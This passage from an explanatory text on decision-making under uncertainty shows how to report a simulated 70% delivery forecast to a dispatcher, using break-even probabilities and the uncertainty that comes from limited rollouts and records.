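| Assumptions not checked | The gang moves as the model predicts; the road sensors work; the policy is close to the best available; the rewards reflect the user's priorities |
| Real deliveries on this network | None, so nobody has tested the calibration of the 70% forecast |

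The report has no verbal label. It gives the probability before the score because the dispatcher can compare the probability directly with a break-even chance. With the truck study's payoffs, the break-even chance is 37.5%. A 70% probability is well above that, so the truck should go. If a capture loses 5 points, the break-even chance is 79% and the truck should stay. The negative score is relevant to a dispatcher who agrees with the designer's rewards, but it can mislead one who doesn't.

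The worst simulated result may not be the worst possible one. Even if the model is right, a specific kind of failure that never appeared in 10,000 rollouts could still have a probability of up to about 0.03%.

The narrow range around 70% reflects only the number of rollouts. If the designer based the model on only ten recorded trips, as in the earlier example, the report should also give the wider range of 44% to 86% for the chance of delivery. A dispatcher with the study's payoffs would still send the truck, because even 44% is above the break-even chance. A dispatcher who loses 5 points for a capture would have good reason to collect more records first, because the range includes that dispatcher's break-even chance of 79%.
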